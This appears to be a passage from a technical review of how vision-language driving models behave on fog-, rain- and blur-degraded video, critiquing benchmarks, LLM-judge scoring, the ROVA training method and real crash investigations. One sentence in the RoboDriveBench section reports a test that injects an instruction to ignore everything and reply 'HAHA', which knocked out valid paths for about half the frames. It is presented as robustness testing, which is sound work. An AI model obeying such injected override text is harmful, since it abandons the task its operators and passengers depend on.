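He et al. use GPT-4o to score PVRBench explanations from 0 to 5 on each of Fragility, Consistency, Belief, Recovery and Attention. Higher scores are better except on Fragility. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the average of the other four scores falls from 3.41 on clean video to 2.55 on degraded video.

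The paper doesn't define any of the five scores. It describes GPT-4o as rating coherence, awareness of the degradation and use of evidence, and refers to a prompt in the appendix. But that prompt has GPT-4o rate whether one explanation matches another, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. Nobody could reproduce the five scores from this description, and it's unclear what a fall in "Belief" would mean for a diagnosis.

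The explanation scores also provide almost no information beyond accuracy when comparing models. Across the sixteen models before training with ROVA, the average explanation score on degraded video correlates with accuracy at about 0.99. This may be because models that reason well also answer well, or because GPT-4o rates an explanation more highly when it leads to the right answer.

With the matching prompt, as in DriveBench, the judge doesn't receive the visual input. The model's explanation for the degraded input therefore gets full marks for repeating a parked car that the model invented in its explanation for the clean input. If the clean-input explanation describes a clear road and the degraded-input one correctly notes that fog hides everything beyond 30 metres, the judge may treat this as a contradiction and give the degraded-input explanation 0.

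He and colleagues use this prompt with GPT-4o to reward explanations during ROVA training, and then use GPT-4o to score the trained model. Some of the improvement could therefore be specific to how GPT-4o scores explanations. This effect is probably small, because training with rewards from Qwen3-13B instead gave almost the same average score (2.97 versus 2.99).

*Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision from the explanation more clearly. It tests seven open VLMs on driving scenes without the usual road structure, using six camera views and twenty kinds of degradation. It scores multiple-choice answers by exact match and gives planning questions more weight. A language model grades the free-text answers, including their coherence and fit with the images. According to Mammen and colleagues, USB, like DriveBench, shows that VLMs can still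 give plausible answers when the images are degraded.

A robotics benchmark shows how far explanation scores and answers can diverge. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) scored nine models on 1,112 questions about robots and people carrying out tasks. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL both correctly answered "withdraw bolt" but gave very different reasons, which scoring only the answer would have missed.

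Models also got good marks for explanations that came with wrong answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions about a robot arm, the nine models chose the right answer 27% to 36.5% of the time, while their explanations scored between 52.5% and 71.5%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the explanation score averages ten ratings and an answer is either right or wrong, but an explanation score of 70% doesn't mean that the reasoning led to the right action.

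The "faithfulness" rating, one of the ten, measures how well an explanation matches a reference explanation, not whether it reflects how the model decided. A model could score perfectly by guessing the answer and then writing an explanation that matches the reference.

Dissanayake and colleagues compared the GPT-4o judge with three volunteers on 50 questions. GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0% and the volunteers gave it 65.0%. This check seems to have covered the answers, because 60.0% is close to Gemini's overall score for answers (60.6%) and well below its score for explanations (72.3%). It is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4o can judge explanations. Raters can also disagree about individual questions and still give similar average scores, so testers who use a model as a judge should compare its ratings with human ones clip by clip.

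A language model can also sort explanations by type of error. *Drive-P2D* (2026) trains a small model to tag problems in a VLM's written analysis of a driving scene, such as faulty logic or a missing feature. These tags describe the text and may not identify what caused the error. They still help testers choose which clips to test first, such as those whose explanations leave out a visible road user.

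### Testing a single explanation

Suppose a model answers "Turn Left" and explains, "A parked van blocks the road ahead and the street on the left is clear, so I should turn left." The right answer is "Go Ahead", because the road continues past the van. The tester can check each claim in the explanation.

1. Split it into separate claims. Here they are that there is a parked van, that it blocks the road, and that the street on the left is clear.

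2. Have people check each claim against the frames the model received, with "supported", "contradicted" and "cannot tell" as options. In this case, the van is there but doesn't block the road.

3. Ask the model about the false claim in a new conversation, for example whether the road continues past the van. If it now answers correctly, the explanation is poor evidence of a perception error.

4. With an open model, replace the false claim in the explanation with a true one, such as "a parked van stands beside the road", and let the model continue from there. Delete the words "so I should turn left", or they will give away the answer. As a control, paraphrase the original claim without changing its meaning.

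5. Run the original question ten or more times with different seeds. If the model answers "Turn Left" nearly every time but gives several unrelated reasons, those reasons are probably not what produces the answer.

If the answer changes to "Go Ahead" after the correction but not after the paraphrase, the answer depended on the false claim. The model may have misjudged the van's position, or it may have written a familiar sentence about parked vans and then followed it. Repeating step 4 without the video helps separate the text's influence from that of the images.

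A model's explanation can also describe the scene accurately but cite something irrelevant to the decision. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and another car parked on the right. The green light is the reason to proceed. The pedestrian would matter only if they stepped into the road. The parked car doesn't matter at all, so an explanation that cites it gives the wrong reason, even though the car is there.

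Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such differences. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four models did worse than chance. Models that did better on these questions were not reliably better at adjusting their planned path when the scene changed, for instance when the light turned red, though a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate link. These results give no reason to assume that a model that explains causes well also acts on them, so a tester who wants to know whether the parked car mattered should erase it from the frames and run the model again.

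## From wrong answers to wrong paths on the road

A wrong answer does harm only if it changes how the vehicle moves, and the harm depends on how long the answer lasts as well as which direction it gives. Suppose a car is travelling at 5 metres per second when the model wrongly answers "turn left", and the car steers along an arc with a 15-metre radius. If the model corrects itself after half a second, the car has moved only about 20 centimetres sideways. If the wrong answer lasts two seconds, the car is about 3 metres off course and probably in another lane.

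Other software can also block the turn, for example if the map shows no street there. Conversely, a model can correctly answer "go ahead" and still plan a path that clips a parked car. Testers therefore need to score the path as well as the answer.

### What the usual measures miss

Displacement error is the average distance between the planned positions and those of the recorded car, usually 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. Collision rate is the share of planned paths on which the car would overlap with another road user's recorded position. The PDM Score (PDMS) combines several checks on a 4-second plan into a number from 0 to 100. *GWMDriveVLA* gives the formula as

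PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays in the drivable area. Failing either normally makes the whole score zero. EP is the share of the achievable distance that the plan covers. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

These measures can give very different results. For example, a tester might add thick fog to a clip from a clear day in which the car drives straight past a parked car at 50 km/h. In the fog, obstacles become visible only 25 metres ahead, but a car at that speed needs about 40 metres to stop.

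| Plan | Displacement error | Collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared | 2.3 m | No | 94 |
| Keeps its speed but drifts into the parked car | 0.6 m | Yes | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0 m | No | 100 |

*Invented plans, with the recorded car's distance as full progress.*

Braking is the right response to the fog, but it has the largest displacement error because the recorded driver had a clear view and no reason to slow down. Keeping to 50 km/h scores perfectly on all three measures, since nobody happened to be in the road. Any test that adds fog to clear-weather recordings has this problem. Footage recorded in real fog largely avoids it, because the driver was in the fog too.

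Collision rate doesn't count near misses or paths that leave the road. It also depends on which road users the tester includes. In *GWMDriveVLA*, the collision figures for one model cover vehicles and pedestrians, while those for another cover only vehicles. For both collision rate and PDMS, the other road users move as they did in the recording whatever path the model plans, so they can't brake or swerve to avoid the car.

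PDMS can also drop to zero after a small change in the path. In one scene, *GWMDriveVLA* compares six plans from the same model, and the best and worst are never more than 46 centimetres apart. Two of the six score about 87, and the other four score zero because they leave the drivable area. A zero doesn't show that the path changed much, so testers should also report the distance between the plans.

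A high PDMS doesn't guarantee that consecutive plans agree, either. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of the model ReCogDrive-2B from 86.36 to 90.71, but its score for extended comfort, which measures this consistency, fell from 86.18 to 27.50. A car that receives a noticeably different path at every update may swerve or jerk even if each path is safe.

Displacement error is a poor guide to how well a model drives when its plans move the car. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that the planner UniAD has a displacement error of 0.73 metres and a closed-loop driving score of 45.81. Another planner, TCP-traj, has a larger error of 1.70 metres but a better driving score of 59.90. TCP-traj had the advantage of learning from an expert system's internal features, but its better driving does not show up in its displacement error.

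A planner may achieve a low displacement error without using the cameras, because a car's current speed and direction predict much of its path over the next three seconds. *GWMDriveVLA* cites earlier work in which planners barely got worse with blank images. But with blank images, the displacement error of BridgeAD, the model in *Bridging Past and Future*, rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%.

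### RoboDriveBench: planned paths in synthetic bad weather

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, which measures displacement error and collision rate on scenes from nuScenes. The benchmark has six visual degradations (darkness, brightening, snow, fog, rain and motion blur) at three strengths each, and five others that corrupt the text prompt. The paper reports 5,689 frames, but its total of 64,559 predictions across 11 degradations implies 5,869.

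One of the seven systems, DriveVLM, is a rebuilt version of the original model. The original's code and some of its training data are not public, so Liao and colleagues rebuilt it on another VLM, LLaVA-Interleave, and trained it only on nuScenes. The figures below come from their supplementary table for this version.

| Condition | Mean displacement error | Mean collision rate | Collision rate at 3 seconds |
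|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 m | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| Light brightening | 0.68 m | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| Light fog | 0.79 m | 0.42% | 0.90% |
| Hard fog | 0.82 m | 0.45% | 0.94% |
| Hard snow | 0.92 m | 0.49% | 1.04% |
| Hard darkness | 0.94 m | 0.54% | 1.14% |
| Strong brightening | 0.92 m | 0.57% | 1.17% |

*Results for the rebuilt DriveVLM. The means are over 1, 2 and 3 seconds.*

Hard fog raises the displacement error by 13 centimetres, or 19%, and the collision rate by 55%, though collisions are still rare. If the three-second rate counts each frame once, the number of frames with a collision rises from about 35 to about 55. Frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a few badly handled scenes could account for the whole increase.

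Light brightening slightly improves both measures, but this is probably noise, since the three-second collision rate differs from the clean one by only about four frames. The software always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. More likely, a small change in the image shifted a few borderline plans. Hard fog increases the collision rate by about six times that difference, and light fog alone produces most of the same increase, so the effect of fog is probably real.

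Models with the same displacement error can have different collision rates. Across the three strengths of fog, the rebuilt DriveVLM and UniAD both average an error of 0.81 metres, but their collision rates average 0.44% and 0.56%. On clean images, UniAD's rate is 0.13%, less than half of DriveVLM's.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based systems are more robust to most visual degradation. That conclusion relies partly on ratios to the clean result, which make a model look less robust if its collision rate was low to begin with. VAD, a planner without a language model, has a collision rate of 0.30% in fog, lower than DriveVLM's 0.44%. In snow, however, VAD's rate is much higher, at 0.89% against DriveVLM's 0.49%.

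The clean baseline for OpenEMMA, another rebuilt system, looks suspicious. OpenEMMA's displacement error is 0.95 metres on clean input and 1.06 to 1.11 metres under every degradation at every strength, even when only the text prompt is corrupted. Because the increase hardly depends on the type or strength of degradation, it may come from some other difference in the clean test's setup. Apart from that increase, OpenEMMA's paths barely change with the weather, perhaps because the model also receives five seconds of the car's speed and curvature.

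A VLM that writes its path as text can also fail to produce a usable one. Liao and colleagues point out that the usual measures exclude these cases, which can make a failing model appear safer. When they inserted an instruction to ignore everything and reply "HAHA", their own model, RoboDriveVLM, produced no valid path for 2,916 frames, about half the total, yet its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%.

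The correction for invalid outputs is to divide the degraded result by the clean one and multiply by 1 plus the share of outputs that are invalid. This is lenient, because a model that produces no usable path half the time gets a penalty of only 50%. The rebuilt DriveVLM had at most 13 invalid outputs at any fog strength, so the problem is small for that model in fog. Testers should still report the number of invalid outputs and decide what the vehicle would do without a path.

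### GWMDriveVLA: small average losses and complete failures

*GWMDriveVLA* measures PDMS on 12,146 moments from real drives under nine synthetic degradations: blur, motion blur, darkening, overexposure, compression, noise, fog, rain and snow. The table shows the weather results for six of its models.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 89.33 | 89.21 | 86.02 |
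| ReCogDrive-8B RL | 90.91 | 88.70 | 89.06 | 85.09 |
| Qwen-Drive RL | 90.50 | 89.01 | 90.00 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 82.57 | 84.83 | 78.28 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 59.22 | 79.75 | 56.87 |
| NoRD IL | 76.57 | 71.94 | 76.84 | 73.21 |

*PDMS in synthetic weather. RL marks reinforcement learning, and IL marks training by imitation only.*

The top five models score within two points of each other on clean images, but about 32 points separate the best from the worst in snow. AutoVLA loses 30 points in fog even though it receives 12 images, four from each of three cameras. The fog appears in all of them, so the earlier frames don't provide a clear view either.

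DriveBase+ still scores 53 when uniform grey replaces every image, so the cameras contribute about 38 of its 91 points.

The grey-image test also changes which model looks more robust, from NoRD IL to DriveBase+. Averaged over fog, rain, snow and overexposure, NoRD IL loses 2.07 points and DriveBase+ loses 2.36. But NoRD IL depends less on the cameras, since it loses only 18.6 points with grey images. Bad weather and overexposure therefore remove 11% of what the cameras contribute to NoRD IL's score, compared with 6% for DriveBase+.

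A small average loss can hide complete failures. Under strong blur, with a radius of 6 pixels, the average score of DriveBase+ falls by 1.34 points, but 4.69% of its plans score zero. On clean images, about 3.3% scored zero in repeated runs of one trained version. An extra 1.4 failures per 100 plans, each losing over 90 points, would explain nearly the whole fall in the average, so most of the other plans may have hardly changed.

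Under corruption, ReCogDrive-8B RL planned paths that led to collisions in six scenes that met a fixed selection rule. The rule also required each failing plan to be at least 2 metres from another plan, apparently DriveBase+'s safe one, so the failures are hard to attribute to a small shift across a scoring threshold.

A composite score can also fall without the plan becoming less safe. In the scene that *GWMDriveVLA* tests at several strengths of blur, the comparison model (a version of DriveBase+ with a frozen VLM) scores 94.42 on the clean image and 86.37 at a blur radius of 5. The scoring formula caps a plan at 83.3 if it fails the comfort check and at 58.3 if it fails the time-to-collision check. The plan at radius 5 must therefore have passed every check, and the whole loss comes from progress, which fell from about 87% to 67% of the achievable distance.

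Planning a shorter path may be a sensible response to a blurred view. At a radius of 6, however, the path leaves the drivable area and the score is zero. Before that point, the score fell gradually because the path got shorter, and the safety terms showed no sign that the model was about to fail. Anyone diagnosing a path error should therefore look at the individual terms as well as the total.

### Letting the plan move the vehicle

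RoboDriveBench and the degradation tests in *GWMDriveVLA* are open-loop. Many closed-loop tests use Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as having 220 routes, each about 150 metres long, that include situations such as busy city traffic, unprotected turns and merging onto a highway.

Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. Under CARLA's standard penalties, a car that completes the route but hits another vehicle once scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route. A report therefore has to include the collision count with the score to distinguish the two.

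*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) runs five models on ten of these routes, with clean images and with heavy noise. Using the same routes makes the comparison fair, but with only ten, one extra failure changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. The noise covers both near and far objects, so the results may not carry over to fog. *GWMDriveVLA* cites Bench2Drive-Robust, a larger effort on closed-loop driving under disturbances a deployed car might meet.

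*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of a driving model, which may not be a VLM. The model completed all three runs in normal conditions but failed 11 of 12 runs with wet ground, mud, sun or raindrops, by colliding, oversteering or leaving the road. In the sun, its average distance from the intended line was 76% greater than in normal conditions.

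A version fine-tuned for these conditions completed every run. In mud, the original model failed all three runs but steered more smoothly on average than the fine-tuned version, so smooth steering is not a reliable sign of safe driving. A failed run may also end before the hardest part of the route, which can make its averages look better than they should.

To test how fog affects driving in closed loop, a tester should run each route several times in clear air and several times at each visibility level, with the same traffic and starting position. For an occlusion test, a simulated pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van at a fixed distance from the car. Running the same route without the pedestrian shows how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

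Avoiding a hidden pedestrian also depends on how cautiously the car was driving before the pedestrian became visible. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 19 metres, so it would stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 25 metres ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h would still be moving at about 44 km/h when it reached the pedestrian, even if its model detected them immediately. An error in choosing the earlier speed could therefore be mistaken for a late detection.

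In closed-loop testing, a clean run and a degraded run are no longer a matched pair once the vehicle acts differently in them, because its cameras then record different views. The tester should find the first moment when the two runs' commands differ, since a collision ten seconds later may only be a consequence of the first error. Frames saved from just before that moment can be used for the cue questions and other single-clip tests.

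Drones and indoor robots need measures that allow for recovery. PVRBench's drone questions score a single choice, but a robot that enters the wrong corridor can turn around. Tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions often use success weighted by path length, which for one successful run is

shortest route ÷ distance travelled

An unsuccessful run scores zero. A robot that takes a wrong turn and travels 40 metres to its goal scores 0.5 if the shortest route is 20 metres. A drone that reaches its goal after brushing a power line could score 1, so collisions need a separate count. Running either machine on the same directions with clear and foggy camera images would show how many wrong turns it corrects and how many end the task.

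### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Investigations of real crashes provide evidence that simulations can't, but they usually give much less detail about the software. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that a human driver has to supervise. According to an NHTSA statement in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, FSD "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" and their software to detect the road ahead.

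NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, to assess whether FSD could detect and respond appropriately to reduced visibility. It later listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that can lead to a recall.

The document that opened the new stage in March 2026 covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately (NHTSA, 2026). This problem is narrower than choosing a wrong path. It resembles a model's failure to detect that its frames don't contain enough evidence, with the driver as the fallback.

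The analysis was still open in July 2026. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report based on the trade site Electrek, describes 24 information requests that NHTSA sent to Tesla on July 2, with replies due by August 12. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us". The inquiry also covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

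These records show that crashes happened while FSD was in use and visibility was reduced, and that NHTSA considers the warning system worth investigating. They don't provide a crash rate. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could be many or few, depending on how far those vehicles drove with FSD in fog or glare. Interpreting a rate would also require a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions.

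The number of crashes is uncertain too. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA was checking six more crashes for a possible link, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla may have under-reported related crashes. The injury counts also differ. FOX 13 Seattle refers to two injury crashes besides the fatal one, but NHTSA lists two injury incidents with one person injured and one killed, so the fatal crash is probably one of the two.

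The cause of each crash is harder to establish than the number of crashes. The camera may have failed to capture an object, the software may have missed one that was visible, or the driver may have had too little warning to take over. NHTSA's documents on the case don't describe FSD as a VLM, so the crashes are not evidence about how VLMs behave in fog.

### Waymo in the November 2026 floods

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the company has to decide when they should operate. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo says its system successfully handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. The cars use radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, and clean their sensors automatically. For snow, Waymo combines road driving, closed-course tests and simulation, and says it will set rules for when cars can operate in local conditions. These are the company's own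 claims, and the post gives no error rates for any type of weather.

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) lists a second, disabled car elsewhere in the city. Waymo paused the service around 11 a.m. and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

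Waymo's second pause in Bay Area service began at 4 a.m. on November 23. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that it was a precaution ahead of forecast storms. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor said the pause would continue indefinitely.

Waymo chose to pause service in those conditions, which doesn't show that its cars can't drive in rain. The flood may not have been a visibility problem, because a car can detect water and still be unable to judge its depth. Stopping may then be the right choice, but on Oak Street the problem was that the car stopped where it blocked other traffic.

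At least three explanations fit that description. The car may have failed to detect that a neighbouring lane was passable. It may have detected the lane but followed a rule against driving near moving water, or it may have been waiting for instructions from a remote worker. Neither Waymo's post nor these news reports attribute the stop to a VLM.

### Turning an incident into a diagnosis

To decide between such explanations, an investigator needs the frames the software received, at the same resolution and with their timestamps. A bystander's video can't replace these frames because it has a different viewpoint and may show a gap that was hidden from the car. The investigator also needs the radar and laser data if the car used them, the objects the software detected, the paths it considered, the software version, and logs of the commands and the measured steering and braking.

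For a car with a supervising driver, the records should also include warnings and the driver's inputs. For a robotaxi, they should include messages to and from remote staff. Without these, an investigator could mistake a person's decision for the model's.

With the original inputs and a copy of the same software, the investigator can replay the moment and change one thing at a time. In the Oak Street case, the investigator could remove the spouting water from the camera images and other sensor data but keep the lane layout the same. If the software then chose the passable lane, the water affected the decision. If it still stopped, the investigator would check whether the passable lane appeared in the software's record of the scene.

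## Repairing the failure and checking the repair

Once a tester has found a likely cause of a wrong turn, a repair aimed at that cause also tests the diagnosis. If a passing truck misled the model in half of the frames, removing those frames should change "turn left" back to "go ahead". If the answer stays the same, the truck probably wasn't the cause, or wasn't the only one.

| Suspected fault | Repair that should help | Result that counts against the diagnosis |
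|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | More frames, another sensor, or training to abstain | People find the evidence in the original frames |
| Perception error | Training on degraded video | Training on clean video helps just as much |
| Decision error | Training on the choice of action | A clearer image alone corrects the action |
| Default answer | Training with balanced answers | The answer already changes correctly with the scene |

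A repair can work for a different reason than the one intended, because training changes several things at once. Training on foggy clips may help a model detect faint cues, but it also teaches the model how the questions are worded and which answers are common.

### How ROVA works

ROVA, the training method that He and colleagues introduced with PVRBench, is meant for models whose answers change when the view gets worse. It has five steps:

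1. Software makes a degraded copy of a clip, using one of four groups of effects (lighting, camera motion, occlusion or weather), and shuffles the copy's frames.

2. The model judges how hard the degraded copy is. The software skips clips that the model finds easy with a confidence above 0.8. It stores clips that are too hard, has the model judge them again every 50 training steps, and drops them after three attempts.

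3. The model writes several explanations and answers for both versions of each remaining clip.

4. Each response earns 1 point for the required format, 1 for a correct answer, and up to 1 for agreement between the two versions. Of that last point, 0.7 is for the same answer and 0.3 for matching reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o.

5. The software makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It treats the responses to the clean clip as a fixed reference, so training moves the degraded responses towards the clean ones.

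Training used about 32,500 examples and four graphics processors. The table shows PVRBench accuracy before and after.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Degraded, before | Degraded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL 13B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Embodied-R 7B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
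| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

*Effect of ROVA training on answer accuracy.*

Training shrinks the gap between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on clean and degraded videos from 18 points to 6. The test videos are the same before and after training, so missing evidence can't explain the errors that training corrected, unless the model became better at guessing. Running both versions of the model without the video would show how much guessing contributes to the improvement.

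The gain doesn't show whether the model got better at perception or at decisions. ROVA rewards the final answer and the explanation, and a model could score higher on either by detecting fainter cues or by using the same cues better. Asking about the cue and the action separately, before and after training, would show which improved.

Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the benefit is fairly general. They trained Qwen3-VL 13B on only two groups of effects at a time. The model scored 0.525 under occlusion after training with weather and camera shake, but only 0.504 after training with weather and occlusion. It therefore didn't need training with occlusion to score well under it. But the same software produced all four groups of effects, so this doesn't show that the benefit would extend to real mud or fog.

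### What the agreement reward teaches

It makes sense to target agreement with the clean answer when that answer is right and the degraded clip still supports it. The rewards below assume that the right answer is "go ahead" and that the explanations match whenever the answers do.

| Answer on clean clip | Answer on degraded clip | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Go ahead | 3 |
| Go ahead | Turn left | 1 |
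| Go ahead | Cannot tell | 1 |
| Turn left | Turn left | 2 |
| Turn left | Go ahead | 2 |

*Rewards under the published weights, if the correctness point depends on the degraded answer.*

If an occluder hides everything relevant, "cannot tell" is the justified answer, but it scores no higher than a wrong turn. A random guess among three directions scores 1.67 points on average, so training favours guessing over abstaining. It favours "go ahead" even more if that is usually the right answer in the training clips.

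The difficulty check in step 2 should keep such clips out, but it relies on the model being trained to measure difficulty. The software deferred 11.8% of clips as too hard early in training and 3.5% by the end. The share of clips that nobody could answer shouldn't fall as the model learns, because it depends on the clips. Either most of the clips deferred early on were answerable, or the check later accepted some that weren't. Having people inspect a sample of the accepted clips would help show which explanation is right.

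He and colleagues show a trained model being cautious in dense fog. It treated visibility as limited to 30 metres and did not assume that the path continued. They also say it correctly placed a crane more than 200 metres away in dense fog. If the fog was equally thick in both cases, the model can't have worked out that distance from the frames. When visibility is 30 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, an object 200 metres away keeps about two billionths of its contrast.

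The table also shows that when the clean answer is wrong, repeating the wrong turn on the degraded clip earns as much as correcting it. The published pseudocode may make this worse, because it awards the correctness point for the clean answer. If the actual code does the same, repeating the error earns 2 points and correcting it earns 1.

He and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward that, when the clean answer was wrong, directed the model towards a correct response from the same group. Accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.46 on degraded video and from 0.53 to 0.52 on clean video. They explain that by the middle of training the clean answer was wrong for fewer than 20% of training samples, so the new reward seldom applied. The trained model still gets 47% of clean PVRBench questions wrong, so the training questions must have been much easier. Copied errors could matter more on harder questions.

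Shuffling adds another risk for questions about turns. If frame order is the only evidence that a drone turned left, shuffling removes that evidence, but the model still receives the full reward for answering "left".

### Conflicting figures for ROVA

He and colleagues' main table and the text on efficiency both give 0.47 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model, but other tables disagree.

| Training | Efficiency table | Text about that table | Timing table |
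|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video only | 0.45 | – | 0.330 |
| Clean-degraded pairs, no selection by difficulty | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.368 |
| Full ROVA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.391 |

*Reported accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B after three kinds of training.*

Selecting clips by difficulty therefore adds 5, 10 or 2.3 points, depending on which reported results are compared. The timing table probably reports results on a validation set after one pass through the data, because its 0.391 matches a result that He and colleagues describe that way elsewhere. The table also gives the most useful comparison. Training only on clean video reaches 0.330, adding degraded copies raises the score by 3.8 points, and selecting clips by difficulty raises it by another 2.3.

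How much of ROVA's benefit is specific to degraded video depends on which of the two published baselines for clean accuracy is correct. If the untrained model scores 0.51 on clean video, ROVA adds only 2 points there and 14 on degraded video, so nearly all of the benefit is specific to degradation. If it scores 0.43, as in the efficiency table, ROVA adds 10 points on clean video, and most of the benefit is probably a general improvement. Anyone who wants to use ROVA as evidence about the cause of errors should first rerun the untrained model on clean and degraded video.

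The pseudocode also updates the model on each clip before checking whether that clip is too hard, while the text describes selecting clips before training. The code would show which order He and colleagues used.

### Training on GRAPE-Bench's synthetic videos

He, Zhang and colleagues tested a repair on natural footage, which ROVA's main results don't include. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about synthetically degraded videos, with no real clips in the training data, then tested it on GRAPE-Bench's real driving clips.

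They compared three methods. The simplest trained the model to output only the correct letter. The second trained it to write up to two sentences of reasoning before the letter. The third continued training the reasoning model as a student, with a frozen copy of it as the teacher. The student wrote a response to the degraded clip, and the teacher, which received the clean clip, calculated the probability it would have given each word of that response. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and made the correct letter more likely.

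| Natural condition | Untrained | Letter only | With reasoning | Reasoning and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 73.7% | 79.2% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Snow | 74.9% | 79.0% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Night | 77.3% | 81.8% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Fog | 84.0% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| All clips | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |

*Accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GRAPE-Bench's natural set.*

The student that scored 80.4% learned from a teacher that received both the clean clip and the correct answer. When the teacher received only the clean clip, the student scored 80.8%, a difference of only about seven questions. The teacher therefore didn't need the correct answer, but the method still needs an answer key because the student also learns from the correct answer letters.

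He, Zhang and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged during training, so the gain must come from the language model handling the same visual tokens differently. The encoder had therefore kept the information needed for the questions the model newly answered correctly, and correcting those answers didn't require a better camera or image filter.

However, the gain may have little to do with bad weather. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the clean versions of the same clips. Such a model would also learn what driving questions look like and how to choose between the options. On level 2 questions, which ask about a detail or relation, accuracy rose from 78.3% to about 82% within the first 3,000 training questions and then hardly changed. The model may have adapted quickly to the task, although it could also have quickly learned to handle degradation.

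More training can improve a model's accuracy on synthetic data while making it worse on real footage. At a high learning rate (larger changes to the model at each update), extending training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised synthetic accuracy from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered accuracy on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%, below that of the untrained model.

With a learning rate one-thirtieth as large, two training passes gave 87.3% on synthetic video and 81.8% on natural video. The two models differ by about one correct answer on the 897 synthetic validation questions but by nearly 120 on the 1,716 natural ones. A tester who chose between them by synthetic accuracy would pick the worse one for real roads. The tester therefore needs some natural footage to choose the settings and different natural footage for the final test.

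### Steering between basic and hard questions

He, Zhang and colleagues also changed Qwen3.5-9B's answers without changing its weights. They learned two lists of 4,096 numbers, u and d, and added

s = u + λd

to the activations at one layer of the language model. A tester can set λ anywhere between −1, which favours hard questions, and +1, which favours basic ones.

On synthetic driving videos, moving λ from −1 to +1 raised accuracy on basic questions from 81.4% to 88.4% and lowered it on hard ones from 69.8% to 64.3%. Overall accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 78.8%. The test had only 129 questions per level, so these changes amount to nine more correct answers on basic questions and seven fewer on hard ones. On natural videos, with separately trained vectors, basic accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.4% and hard accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.2%.

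For a given λ, steering adds the same numbers whatever the scene, so it can't supply a missing cue. It adds them only at the text tokens after the video, which leaves the visual tokens unchanged. At least some wrong answers to basic questions must therefore arise after the model has encoded the frames.

This could be useful in a car, where noticing a red light matters more than counting vehicles. But the training sorted questions by difficulty, so a high λ doesn't specifically favour safe actions. A tester would need to measure wrong turns at each setting.

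### Training a model to abstain

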